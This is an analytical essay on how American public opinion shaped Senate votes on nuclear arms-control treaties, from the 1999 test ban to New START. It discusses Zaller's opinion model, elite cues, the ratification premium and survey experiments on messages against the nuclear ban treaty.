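A ban on all nuclear tests, including underground ones, had been popular for decades before the Senate voted on one. Support for the general idea was 75 percent in 1977, 69 percent in 1984, 85 percent in 1988 and 80 percent in January 1994, according to the list from the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against (Voteview, *Key Vote 106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325*). It was the first arms-control agreement the Senate had rejected in the nuclear age, according to *Senate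 Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999).

Leaders divided over the test ban treaty mainly by party. International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), a government fact sheet, listed military leaders who supported it. One was General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had told senators on 6 October that the treaty would make the world safer. Almost all Democratic senators voted for it. Republicans had failed to remove President Clinton from office that February, and Jeong describes them as determined to deny him any success in foreign policy. When Clinton saw that he lacked the votes, he asked to withdraw the treaty, but Republican leaders held the vote anyway.

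Much of the public did not know about the Senate's vote on the test ban treaty. Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999) reports that 49 percent had heard about the vote within a week. Pew's question told respondents the result, however. Gallup asked people a few days later what the Senate had done, without telling them, and 26 percent knew that it had defeated the treaty. More people, 65 percent, had heard of the treaty itself.

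Moore (1999), *Public Supports Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Principle*, reports that when Gallup asked whether the Senate should have ratified or defeated the treaty, 59 percent chose ratification and 29 percent defeat. When Gallup also offered the choice of withdrawing the treaty and considering it later, 44 percent chose ratification, 21 percent withdrawal and 19 percent defeat. Pew Research Center's *Test-Ban Treaty Final Topline* (1999) reports that 47 percent called the Senate's vote a bad thing and 26 percent a good thing, while 12 percent volunteered "neither" or some other answer and 15 percent did not know. The treaty's supporters outnumbered its opponents on all three questions, but they were a majority only when the choice was between ratification and defeat.

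Republican voters were more divided than their senators, who were nearly unanimous. In Gallup's poll, 50 percent of Republican voters favoured ratification and 39 percent favoured defeat. In Pew's poll, 37 percent were on each side.

The two polls differ on whether people who had followed the debate were more opposed to the treaty. Pew found that 35 percent of those who had heard something of the senators' reasons thought the rejection was a good thing, compared with 21 percent of those who had not. Disapproval of the rejection was also slightly higher among those who had heard the reasons, at 49 percent to 45, because fewer of them were undecided. Among people with an opinion, 58 percent of those who had heard the reasons disapproved, compared with 68 percent of those who had not. Gallup found that 68 percent of people following the issue closely favoured ratification, compared with 55 percent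 of the rest, while 29 percent of each group wanted the treaty defeated. In Pew's poll, the senators' reasons may have persuaded some people, or those who already disliked the treaty may have paid more attention. Pew's better-informed group also contained more men, who were more favourable to the rejection than women.

In 1994, 80 percent wanted the president to push for a test ban. Gallup found 59 percent support in 1999, but its question was so different that it is hard to tell whether support had fallen. Gallup's figure does not fit the account in *If You Lead, They Will Follow*, where Steinbruner and Gallagher say that support was 80 percent or more from the last years of the Cold War onwards, except for a dip in 1997. In a 2004 survey that they cite, 87 percent favoured ratification before reading arguments for and against the treaty, and 84 percent did afterwards.

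If the Senate's vote angered many supporters, they soon forgot it. When Steinbruner, Gallagher and their colleagues asked Americans some years later whether the United States took part in the treaty, 56 percent said it did and 37 percent knew it had not ratified the treaty. Senators who had voted against ratification had little to fear from people who thought the United States was taking part.

### New START, 2010

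President Obama and Russian President Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 14 to 4 in September, with votes from both parties. To reassure Republicans, the administration agreed to raise spending on the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants to $84 billion over ten years, according to Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote*. Senator Kyl, the Republicans' main negotiator, still publicly opposed holding a vote that year. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 to 26.

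CNN asked the public the same question three times. *CNN Opinion Research polling on nuclear issue* (Council for Livable World, 2010) gives the April result, *New START Commands Broad Public Support* (Arms Control Association) gives the November result, and *Majority Of Americans Support START Treaty* (Outside the Beltway) gives the result from just before the vote.

| Poll, 2010 | What people judged | For | Against |
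|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 9–11 April | A signed treaty to reduce each country's nuclear weapons | 70 | 28 |
| AP-GfK, 3–8 November | Ratifying New START | 67 | 29 |
| CNN, 11–14 November | Same as in April | 73 | 23 |
| CBS News, 29 November–2 December | The two countries agreeing to limit nuclear weapons | 82 | 12 |
| Gallup, 3–6 December | A "nuclear arms agreement with Russia" | 51 | 30 |
| CNN, 17–19 December | Same as in April | 73 | 24 |
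| Rasmussen, likely voters, 21–22 December | Senate approval of the treaty | 49 | 37 |

Support in CNN's polls stayed level through eight months of negotiation and argument. It was highest among Democrats, at 86 percent in December, while Republicans were evenly split. These results include no figure for awareness of the treaty, and Gallup's *In U.S., Majority Supports Ratification of START Treaty* (2010) says that its question did not measure how familiar people were with it. Only 40 percent of respondents thought it very important for Congress to finish dealing with the treaty by the end of the year, well below the figures for tax cuts and unemployment benefits.

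In the last four weeks, support in the polls ranged from 49 to 82 percent. The highest figure measured general support, as Gallup pointed out at the time. The Arms Control Association's *Round-up of New START Editorials and Op-Eds* nevertheless presented it as 82 percent in favour of ratifying New START. CNN reminded people that the treaty would reduce both countries' weapons, and almost everyone gave an opinion. Gallup told people much less about the treaty, and 19 percent were undecided. Excluding the undecided, support was 75 percent in CNN's December poll and 63 percent in Gallup's, so the difference in how many people were undecided accounts for almost half of the gap between the original results.

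Polls also disagreed about Russia's reliability. Rasmussen Reports' *Voters Question Whether Russia Will Honor New START Treaty* (2010) reported that 27 percent of respondents trusted Russia to honour the agreement and 49 percent did not, whereas CNN had found that a majority expected it to do so. Republican opinion was also less clear than CNN's results suggest. Soon after the signing, a Quinnipiac University poll cited in Ploughshares Fund's *60% of Americans say Ratify START* found that Republicans opposed ratification by 48 to 43 percent.

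Jeong estimates that a majority in every state supported New START, yet 26 senators voted against it. Jeong found that senators' ideology predicted their votes better than opinion in their states did. Ideology and state opinion were more closely related for New START than for the test ban. The correlation between a senator's conservatism and the state's support for the treaty was −0.68 for New START and −0.40 for the test ban, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures shared about 46 percent of their variation for New START and 16 percent for the test ban.

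Overlapping influences like these are hard to separate statistically, so Jeong also tested state opinion without the ideology score. State opinion was then linked to senators' votes on both treaties, including among Republicans alone. To allow for error in the New START estimates, Jeong repeated the test with 1,000 plausible sets of state figures, and the link held in 999. The test-ban estimates are less reliable because they rest on a single national survey.

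New START expired in February 2026 with no sign that the public had turned against it. Polls that January and May found majorities in favor of keeping limits. But the questions were about limits in general, and a successor with its own limits and inspection rules would have to win support as New START did.

### How SALT II differed

Distrust of Moscow was widespread throughout, so it does not set SALT II apart from the other treaties. In July 1957, 80 percent of Minnesotans said they could not count on Russia to keep a test-ban agreement. In November 1963, 73 percent of Americans said that signing one had not made Russia more peaceful. Most of the public still favoured the test-ban treaty. Opposition to SALT II may have drawn on a distrust that people already held but had seldom acted on.

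The length of the debate does not explain the difference either. The Senate voted seven weeks after the signing in 1963 and ten weeks after it in 1972, but took 37 weeks to vote on New START. That was longer than the 28 weeks between the signing of SALT II and Carter's request that the Senate put it aside.

Division among leaders fits the record better, except in the case of New START. Large majorities in both parties backed the treaties of 1963, 1972 and 1987, while SALT II's prospects in the Senate were in doubt. Leaders also divided over New START, but CNN found no loss of public support.

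Part of that contrast may come from the questions. The polls that recorded SALT II's decline asked only people who had heard of the treaty. CNN asked everyone about New START and told them that it would reduce both sides' weapons, so it could have missed a fall in support among people who were following the debate. The 1963 test ban treaty is a fairer comparison with SALT II, because Gallup also limited that question to people who had heard of the treaty. In August 1963, 63 percent of them wanted the Senate to approve it and 17 percent did not. In June 1979, when awareness was about as high, the figures for SALT II were 48 and 26 percent. SALT II therefore had less support than the test ban among people who knew of it, even before its support fell that summer.

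SALT II also faced a well-organised opposition campaign, a public still learning about the treaty during that campaign, and worsening relations with Moscow. Any of these could have made the difference, and six treaties are too few to separate their effects. The six are also not a representative sample of possible agreements. Jeong points out that presidents seldom submit a treaty unless they expect overwhelming support, and that the Senate has rejected only seven since it turned down the Treaty of Versailles in 1920. Treaties likely to meet strong opposition have mostly not reached the Senate, so the record probably makes public support look more durable than it would be for a more contentious agreement.

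## How opinion changes as more people hear about a treaty

As the share of people Gallup classed as informed about SALT II grew in the year to March 1980, opponents of the treaty became as numerous as supporters. Few people learned much about the treaty's terms, so dislike of those terms may not explain the change. Support can rise or fall at each of several steps: someone makes a claim about the treaty, some people hear it, some of those believe it, and when a pollster calls, people answer from the claims they can recall.

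### Zaller's model

The best-known account of this process is the Receive-Accept-Sample model, which the political scientist John Zaller set out in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In Zaller's view, people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues. They put together an answer when asked, mostly from the ideas that come to mind most easily. He uses the term "consideration" for each reason a person has kept for taking one side.

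Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, gives the central equation:

Probability of change = probability of reception × probability of acceptance, given reception

Reception depends mainly on political awareness, Zaller's term for how closely people follow politics and how well they understand it. The term covers politics in general, so a politically aware person may not have heard of a particular treaty. Acceptance depends on predispositions, such as distrust of a rival country or loyalty to a party. People tend to reject messages that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict, according to *Zaller's RAS Model*, a handout that summarises the book. People who follow politics closely therefore hear more messages and reject more of the unwelcome ones.

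In the last step, the person answers the poll question. Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of anonymous study notes on the book, gives the chance of each answer as a simple proportion. Someone who can recall six reasons to favour a treaty and four to oppose it has a 60 percent chance of saying "favour". The same person could therefore answer differently in two polls even if nobody persuaded them of anything in between.

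### One side speaks, then both

The Bergen Treaty, the invented missile agreement, shows how the steps combine. The figures are also invented, though Zaller used reception rates of 10 and 90 percent in an example too. In this example, only the treaty's critics are speaking, and they claim it will weaken the country. The people in the table lean towards arms control and favour the treaty at the start.

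| Attention to politics | Hear the claim | Accept it, if they hear it | Turn against the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The middle group moves most. The least attentive would mostly believe the claim but seldom hear it, while the most attentive nearly all hear it but recognise it as an argument from the other camp. This pattern depends on how many people the campaign reaches. If the critics reach 80, 90 and 98 percent of the least, middle and most attentive groups, the shares that turn against the treaty become 64, 54 and 20 percent, and the least attentive now move most. The pattern also depends on predisposition. People who distrust arms control have no reason to resist the claim, however attentive they are, so among them the most attentive would move most. *Tests of the one-message model*, a chapter in Zaller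 (1992), tests how the pattern varies with a message's intensity and the issue's familiarity.

Now suppose supporters answer the critics, and each side makes 100 claims. Everyone accepts 80 percent of the claims that suit them and accepts unwelcome claims at the rates in the first table.

| Attention to politics | Claims heard from each side | Welcome claims kept | Unwelcome claims kept | Chance of answering "favour": leans towards arms control | Chance of answering "favour": distrusts arms control |
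|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 50% |
| Middle | 50 | 40 | 30 | 57% | 43% |
| High | 90 | 72 | 18 | 80% | 20% |

The least attentive members of the two camps give the same answers, but the most attentive are 60 points apart. If the camps are equal in size, total support is 50 percent at every level of attention, so a poll that published only the national total would not show the division. Support that began at 70 percent would also fall towards 50 percent in this debate once critics became as audible as supporters, even if no damaging fact about the treaty came out.

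### How well the model fits

Zaller's main evidence for the two-sided version comes from the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, argues that this pattern ties opinion to the messages people heard. A loud pro-war message and a fainter anti-war one that mainly the best informed picked up would produce this split, which would be odd if liberals had only been reasoning their way to a view.

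Enns disagrees about whose opinions change. People who pay little attention miss messages from both sides, so they may hear the two sides in the same proportion as everyone else. If one side sends 20 messages and the other 10, someone who hears a tenth of them and someone who hears nine-tenths both get two-thirds of what they hear from the first side. If opinion depends on that proportion, attentive and inattentive people should change their minds together.

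To test this, Enns used a question about whether people approved of the president's handling of Vietnam. Gallup asked it 41 times, whereas Zaller had four surveys taken two years apart. Approval among people with only an elementary education closely tracked approval among the college-educated (a correlation of 0.87). In 1966 and 1967, approval among the least educated also followed the balance of supportive and critical reports about the war in the *New York Times*.

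That is a serious challenge, though approval of a president is not quite the same as support for a war, education is a rough substitute for attention, and the test against news reports used only 14 observations. A more important limitation for treaties is that Enns left out people who said they didn't know. Much of the change in the SALT II polls came from people who formed an opinion after having none, and Enns's calculation would not have shown that change.

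A test of the model on an international agreement also gave mixed results. In Canada's 1988 election, the governing Conservatives supported a free trade agreement with the United States and the two main opposition parties opposed it. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) analysed interviews with 3,609 voters, about 80 on each day of the campaign. They counted voters who knew which parties wanted closer ties with the United States as having received the parties' messages. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65 percent knew, compared with 30 percent of the least aware third. Voters' predispositions made no difference to whether they knew. Both results fit Zaller's account of reception.

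The evidence supported his account of acceptance less well. Among voters who had received the messages, predispositions strongly influenced opinion on the agreement, but no more strongly among attentive voters than among inattentive ones. Dobrzynska and Blais then estimated that voters predisposed against the agreement became less likely to support it over the campaign, by 66 points for the least aware and 55 points for the most aware. Opposition in these groups rose by only 59 and 43 points because some voters ended up with no opinion, so a long debate can leave some people less sure than before.

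Zaller's defenders could reply that free trade dominated the election, and that in a very intense debate even inattentive people learn which position their side holds. Dobrzynska and Blais accept that this is possible but point out that Zaller's model gives no clear way to measure a debate's intensity in advance, which makes it easy to explain away a failed prediction afterwards. Few treaties are debated that intensely, and the SALT II debate was probably closer to the conditions in which Zaller expects people's attentiveness to matter.

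Graham found no evidence that opinions on arms control spread from a policy elite to an attentive minority and then to everyone else. He thought the general public responded directly to events reported in the media. His view is still compatible with much of Zaller's model, because a senator on the evening news can reach attentive and inattentive viewers at once.

### Knowledge, salience and nuclear weapons

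Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, a research note in *International Organization*, examined whether limited knowledge of the subject or its low salience could explain why ordinary Americans are readier than specialists to support using nuclear weapons. Logan ran parallel survey experiments on three samples: members of the American public before the Ukraine conflict, members of the public after it began, and American military officers and strategists after it began. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the public. Within the public, people who knew a lot about nuclear weapons, or for whom the issue was salient, answered more like the specialists.

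People learn about what interests them, so knowledge of nuclear weapons tends to go with concern about them, though a person can worry about nuclear war without knowing how many warheads exist. Those who know a great deal are also likely to differ from others in education, occupation and politics. Comparing them with people who know less therefore does not show that teaching someone about nuclear weapons would make them more cautious.

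People who are reluctant to use nuclear weapons do not necessarily support a treaty. Several of the best-informed participants in the SALT II debate opposed it because they believed it would weaken deterrence. The study does suggest that most poll answers on nuclear policy come from people who know little about the subject. In a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 30 percent of Americans described themselves as at least somewhat familiar with American nuclear weapons policy.

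### Estimating what an informed public would think

Researchers have three main ways to estimate how opinion would look if people knew more.

Statistical simulation needs only an ordinary survey that includes some factual questions. The researcher estimates how answers vary with knowledge among people of similar age, income, education, party and other traits, then predicts how an otherwise identical person with a top score on the factual questions would answer in place of each respondent, and adds up the predictions. Larry Bartels used this approach to study presidential elections, and Scott Althaus applied it to opinions on policy. In 1988, 29 percent of Americans wanted their country to stay out of problems elsewhere in the world. In Althaus's simulation of a fully informed public, the figure was 18 percent, according to an extract in Bet On It's *Althaus on War and Informed Opinion*. Informed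 opinion was more favourable to involvement abroad but slightly more dovish about using and maintaining military power.

The 11-point difference Althaus found suggests that people who knew less leaned in a particular direction. If ignorance had produced only random mistakes, they would have largely cancelled out, and adding knowledge would hardly have changed overall opinion. The result bears on an earlier claim by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, which Althaus recounts in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, that public opinion as a whole is stable and sensible because it compensates for individuals' erratic answers.

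The weakness of simulation is that it assumes, without observing anyone learn, that people who came to know more would think like similar people who already do. The people who already know more may have become knowledgeable because of their opinions. The factual questions used to measure knowledge also tend to concern politics in general, and whether someone knows which party controls the Senate is a poor guide to how they would react to a treaty's inspection rules.

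Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, measure how people's opinions change as they learn about and discuss a subject. Organisers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing material and bring them together for discussion in small groups. The participants question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the original questions again. They have far more time to think than they would in a telephone interview. They also read, argue, meet people unlike themselves and spend days on a subject they would normally ignore, and any of these could change their opinions.

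Briefing surveys are a cheaper compromise. Respondents read an explanation of a proposal and then arguments for and against it before giving a verdict, without meeting anyone. For *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had experts from each side of the debate check that the briefing was accurate and that the arguments were the strongest available. The survey covered 1,202 adults from online panels, and 74 percent favoured working for a treaty against autonomous weapons.

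To measure how a briefing changes opinion, researchers must compare answers given after it with answers given beforehand or by a similar group that read nothing. The 2004 survey on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty measured support before and after people read arguments from both sides, and support fell by only three points. This small drop offers little evidence that nuclear agreements lose their appeal when people hear the case against them.

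### Facts, arguments and attention

When support falls after people hear more about a treaty, its details may have put them off, or opponents may have persuaded them. They may also have been paying attention for the first time and forming their first opinion. These explanations can all be partly true, but better drafting might help only where the details put people off.

The evidence that facts alone lower support is weak. Support for nuclear testing largely held in the 1950s while the public learned about fallout. *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987) predicts that opinion will change when credible new information casts doubt on widely held beliefs, and stay the same when news repeats what people have heard for years. On that view, the number of facts matters less than whether any of them undermines an assumption behind people's support. A fact can also raise support for a treaty, as the Soviet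 obligation to destroy missiles might have done for SALT II.

SALT II's terms may still have affected the opinions of people who did poorly on quizzes about them. Enns argues that people often keep an impression from a news report after forgetting its contents. Someone might hear that the treaty let Moscow keep its largest missiles, forget this within a week and remain convinced that the treaty was a bad deal. A pollster would record that person as opposed to the treaty and ignorant of its terms.

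The effect of opposing arguments depends on what else people hear, and the poll for the Committee on the Present Danger gave respondents only one side. In a 2025 study, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to imitate a real debate by pairing messages for and against using nuclear weapons. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, whether a message changed opinion depended partly on how new and salient it was. That may help explain the small change in the 2004 test-ban survey, since people had been hearing about a test ban for decades. Arguments against an unfamiliar kind of treaty could have a larger effect because fewer people would have heard them.

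Greater attention to a treaty can accompany either more support or less. In the SALT II polls, opposition grew as attention did. In 1999, however, Gallup found more support for the test ban among people who followed the issue closely than among the rest. People who start following a debate base their opinions on the messages circulating at the time and on what they already believe about the other country or the president.

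A survey experiment could separate the three effects. Researchers could give one randomly chosen group a neutral summary of a treaty's terms, another the best arguments from both sides, and a third both texts. A fourth group would only answer a few questions that made them think about the treaty, and a fifth would go straight to the final question. If support fell as much in the fourth group as in the first, the details would not be the cause.

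### Why a briefing is not a campaign

The strongest reason for caution about all these estimates is that the public never learns about a treaty in the way the estimates assume. A briefing gives everyone the cases for and against the treaty, at the same length and in the same neutral layout. In a campaign, one side may have more money or better speakers, and many people hear only one case, from politicians they already like or dislike.

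In Zaller's model, a briefing raises reception of both sides' arguments to nearly 100 percent. If it also leaves out who supports the treaty, readers are less able to tell which arguments come from their own camp, so they resist fewer of them. In the invented example, suppose that everyone hears all the claims and accepts 80 percent from each side. Both camps then have a 50 percent chance of favouring the treaty. After a campaign, the most attentive members of the two camps had chances of 80 and 20 percent. Total support after the briefing matches total support after the campaign, but the briefing doesn't reproduce the division between the camps, which is what senators would notice. If one side were also louder, the totals would differ too.

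Briefing surveys estimate what people would conclude after hearing both cases, so majority support in them cannot rest entirely on ignorance of the objections. This makes them more useful for judging whether the public could accept a treaty than for forecasting whether it will. Participants may also be unusual. The Maryland survey had a response rate of 7.9 percent, and its panels consisted of people who had volunteered to answer surveys. Weighting can correct for their age or party but not for a greater willingness to read policy arguments.

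### Quick opinions and settled judgments

Daniel Yankelovich, who had expected the public to support SALT II strongly, later distinguished quick opinion from what he called public judgment. People give a quick opinion before they have thought about what a choice would involve, and reach a judgment once they have faced and accepted its drawbacks. His tests for judgment were whether a person's answers stay firm over time and when the wording changes, whether they fit with the person's other views, and whether the person accepts the likely consequences. Information helps, but a person can know every limit in a treaty and still not have decided whether to accept some risk of cheating. Others may have settled that question years ago despite knowing few of the limits.

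By these tests, many answers about SALT II were quick opinions. People endorsed limits on nuclear arms in one answer and called the negotiated limits inadequate in the next, and few seem to have considered what would follow if the Senate rejected the treaty. New START is harder to classify because, although support stayed level in CNN's polls, the question did not ask people to accept any drawbacks.

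Politicians have to guess what voters will think once a decision has had its effects and opponents have attacked it. The political scientist V. O. Key called this latent opinion, and Zaller now believes he gave it too little weight in his own 1992 book. In 1963 President Kennedy privately expected the United States to fail in South Vietnam, but he told a journalist that he could not give the country up to the Communists and still win re-election. Polls at the time did not show that voters were so strongly committed to South Vietnam, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right about how they would have reacted. A senator deciding on an arms-control treaty has to make a similar guess about how voters would react if the other side were later caught cheating.

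## How presidents, parties and experts influence support

Hardly anyone outside government can judge whether a rival country would keep a treaty, so most people look at who supports it and who doesn't. The signals they take from politicians, parties, officials and experts are called elite cues. Some cues help people judge the treaty itself. If a senator who has always distrusted Moscow endorses a treaty with Moscow, people can infer that the terms are probably safe, because that senator would have opposed a bad deal. Other cues only show voters which side their party is on, and voters take the same side. A statement can do both. When a Republican hawk backs a Democratic president's treaty, Republican voters learn that it is probably safe and that supporting it isn't disloyal.

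### Why a dovish president pays more

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) worked out how much an informative cue is worth in the Senate. They start from the familiar idea that only a hawk like Nixon could open relations with China, because nobody would suspect him of weakness. They argue that a dove, a politician keen to cut arms, can also get a treaty approved but must offer more in return.

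Their argument takes the form of a mathematical model. Two countries each spend a share of their resources on the military. People in the home country care about what is left for other uses, and about their country's strength compared with its rival's. The benefit to each person is

(1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + r)

where m is the home country's military share, r is the rival's, and g is how much that person values relative strength. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one. The table applies the formula to invented figures. Both countries spend 25 percent of their resources on the military, and a treaty would cut both to 10 percent. A rival that cheats stays at 25.

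| | g | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| Deciding senator | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| Hawkish president | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 1.31 |

In this example, the president knows whether the rival will comply, but the senator whose vote would complete the two-thirds majority does not. A hawkish president loses badly if the rival cheats, so the senator can infer from a hawk's signature that the rival can be trusted. A dovish president wanted to spend less anyway and comes out slightly ahead even if the rival cheats, so the senator learns nothing from a dove's signature. The senator must believe there is at least a 30 percent chance of compliance to vote yes, and under a dovish president must get that confidence from someone else.

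Kreps and colleagues therefore add a legislator who specialises in defence and knows as much about the rival as the president does. This specialist's endorsement settles the senator's doubts if the specialist would never accept cuts that the rival was going to exploit. But defence specialists in Congress tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and may oppose even a treaty that the rival would honour. The president can then propose smaller cuts, risk defeat, or offer the specialist something in return for an endorsement. The ratification premium is the extra concessions that doves have to make.

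In the model, a bought endorsement still carries information, because a specialist who knew that the rival would cheat would demand more in return, and the other senators can see what the president gave. To judge this, however, they would have to know roughly how much would be fair, which is difficult because it depends on both the specialist's hawkishness and the president's eagerness.

In return for supporting a treaty, specialists usually ask for more spending on forces that it doesn't limit. Asking for road money for their home states would look unseemly and would undermine the claim that the treaty was safe. Because of this extra military spending, a dove's treaty can reduce a country's overall military effort by much less than the headline cuts suggest.

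### What Carter and Obama paid

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties, each with one from a Republican president and one from a Democratic president. Nixon gave up little in his concessions over SALT I, such as investment in a new submarine and a new bomber, because he wanted them anyway. Carter had to give up far more for SALT II. In November 1978 Madeleine Albright, then handling relations with Congress for the National Security Council, estimated that he needed 20 of the 24 undecided senators. His staff hoped that a hawk would persuade them. But Senator Henry Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and Howard Baker, the Republican leader, came out against it in June 1979.

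Busy senators looked for a colleague to follow on SALT because, as Senator Lawton Chiles said, "It hurts your head." Many trusted Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, on military matters. In return for supporting the treaty, Nunn wanted a real increase in defence spending of at least 4 to 5 percent, when Carter had asked for 3. Carter resisted in July, conceded part of it in October and announced an increase of about 4 percent on 12 December. Five days later, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him that America's military position was still slipping. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan before the end of the month. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, believes that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August.

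The Moscow Treaty and New START are a closer match than the earlier pair. President George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads and relied on an older treaty's inspections. No senator voted against it. New START set a somewhat lower limit and had new inspection rules, yet Obama had to promise $80 billion for modernising nuclear weapons when he submitted it in May 2010, and about $4 billion more after Republicans gained seats that November. His officials contacted Senator Kyl at least 30 times over 15 months. When Kyl withdrew his support anyway, Obama won the endorsement of another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, and former secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents argued for the treaty in the *Washington Post*. Even then, only 32 percent of the Republican senators who voted supported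 it, compared with 91 percent for Reagan's INF Treaty in 1988.

These cases fit the argument but are a weak test of it. If a treaty fails, one can always say afterwards that senators wanted too much in return for their votes. Relations with Russia were also worse in 2010 than in 2002, partly because of its 2008 invasion of Georgia. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that senators who fear a treaty is unsafe will behave the same way as senators who want to deny the other party's president a success. Obama's money may therefore have overcome partisan opposition as much as doubts about the treaty's safety.

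The model also leaves out voters. Kreps and colleagues justify this with a Pew survey from December 2010, in which most Americans supported New START but 52 percent had heard only a little about it and 31 percent had heard nothing. They add that voters are more likely to notice a treaty than the spending that secured it, so a president can keep a dovish reputation while paying for new weapons.

### Which experts people listen to

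A separate question is whether an endorsement from an unlikely source persuades the public. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2017) ran nine survey experiments in 2012, each on a different foreign-policy issue and most with about 1,750 Democrats and Republicans. One group read only a short description of the issue. Three other groups also read an opinion that many experts held, which the researchers attributed to experts with no stated party for one group, Democratic experts for another and Republican experts for the third. The rest of the text was the same, so any differences among these three groups beyond chance are due to the label.

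The table shows how many percentage points each message added to the share of people who agreed with the experts on five of the issues. An asterisk marks results that chance could easily explain.

| Expert view | Democrats: no party named | Democrats: Democratic experts | Democrats: Republican experts | Republicans: no party named | Republicans: Democratic experts | Republicans: Republican experts |
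|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratify the International Criminal Court treaty | +12 | +13 | +4* | +27 | +17 | +27 |
| Don't retaliate over China's currency | +23 | +16 | +12 | +16 | +18 | +20 |
| Use the World Trade Organization's dispute system more | +16 | +20 | +4* | +23 | +23 | +34 |
| Move naval forces towards China | +7 | +9 | −1* | +9 | −6* | +5* |
| Adopt "cap and trade" limits on greenhouse gases | +1* | 0* | −11 | 0* | 0* | +11 |

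Guisinger and Saunders attribute the pattern to prior opinion. Experts can persuade more people when few already agree with them, and people listen to almost any expert if the parties aren't yet divided. On the World Trade Organization's dispute system, 75 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans had no opinion at first, and most messages changed opinion substantially. On cap and trade, 59 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans already agreed with the experts. Experts with no party label had no effect on opinion, and experts labelled Republican lost as many Democrats as they gained Republicans, even though Democrats usually favoured the policy.

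Military intervention in Syria fitted this pattern less well. Few people in either party wanted it, so the experts who favoured it should have been able to persuade many of them. Their message raised support by at most 9 points, and when Guisinger and Saunders repeated the experiment during the chemical-weapons crisis of August 2013, the effect was close to zero. They suspect that people had already made up their minds after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

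Guisinger and Saunders studied only nine issues, none of them a nuclear arms treaty, so applying their findings to such treaties takes some guesswork. In CNN's poll of December 2010, the parties were about 35 points apart on New START, slightly less than the 41-point gap on cap and trade. If Guisinger and Saunders are right, scientists with no party label could have done little to raise support for New START by then, but Republican former secretaries of state might have won over some Republican voters. Nuclear testing rarely divided voters by party before 1963, so neutral experts probably had more influence on support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

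### Four messages against the nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons. The United States has not joined, and its government has tried to discredit the treaty. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested whether such efforts could turn Americans against it. They surveyed 1,219 people and compared those who read one of four negative messages with those who read none. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, checked the analysis and reported the results.

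| Message | Reason for opposing the treaty | Change in support for joining, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Its enforcement and verification are weak | −19.1 |
| Security | The US would lose its protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 |
| Group | A social group, rather than the government, is against it | −10.4 |
| Norms | It would undermine the older treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | −8.4 |

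Each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the institutions and security messages can't be ranked, and the effect of the norms message may have been close to zero. Among people who read no message, 72 percent of women and 58 percent of men wanted the United States to join. If the sample had equal numbers of women and men, the institutions message lowered support from about 65 percent to 46 percent.

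Officials who gave a concrete objection, about enforcement or security, had more effect than the message that only reported a group's opposition. But the norms message also gave a reason and did no better than the group message, so the quality of the reason mattered. The effects also varied by party, with the institutions argument persuading Democrats most and the security argument persuading Republicans most.

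None of the four messages had much effect on people's existing opposition to nuclear arms. Similarly, general support for arms limits held steady while support for SALT II fell. By contrast, Vranka, Rosendorf and Smetana (2024), in *Causal beliefs about nuclear deterrence drive nuclear attitudes but not policy preferences*, report that changing Americans' beliefs about deterrence altered their attitudes to nuclear weapons but not the policies they wanted. The results may differ because Herzog and colleagues' messages attacked a particular treaty directly, whereas people have to work out for themselves which policies follow from a belief about deterrence.

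Daarstad and colleagues also divided the results by sex. All four messages lowered women's support, by 18 to 28 points. Only the institutions message clearly lowered men's support, by 17 points. Splitting the sample makes these estimates less certain, and Herzog and colleagues had not planned the comparison. Daarstad and colleagues found no major errors in the original analysis, and the main effects changed little when they classified party loyalty differently. But they reused the same answers, so they did not test whether a new sample would react the same way.

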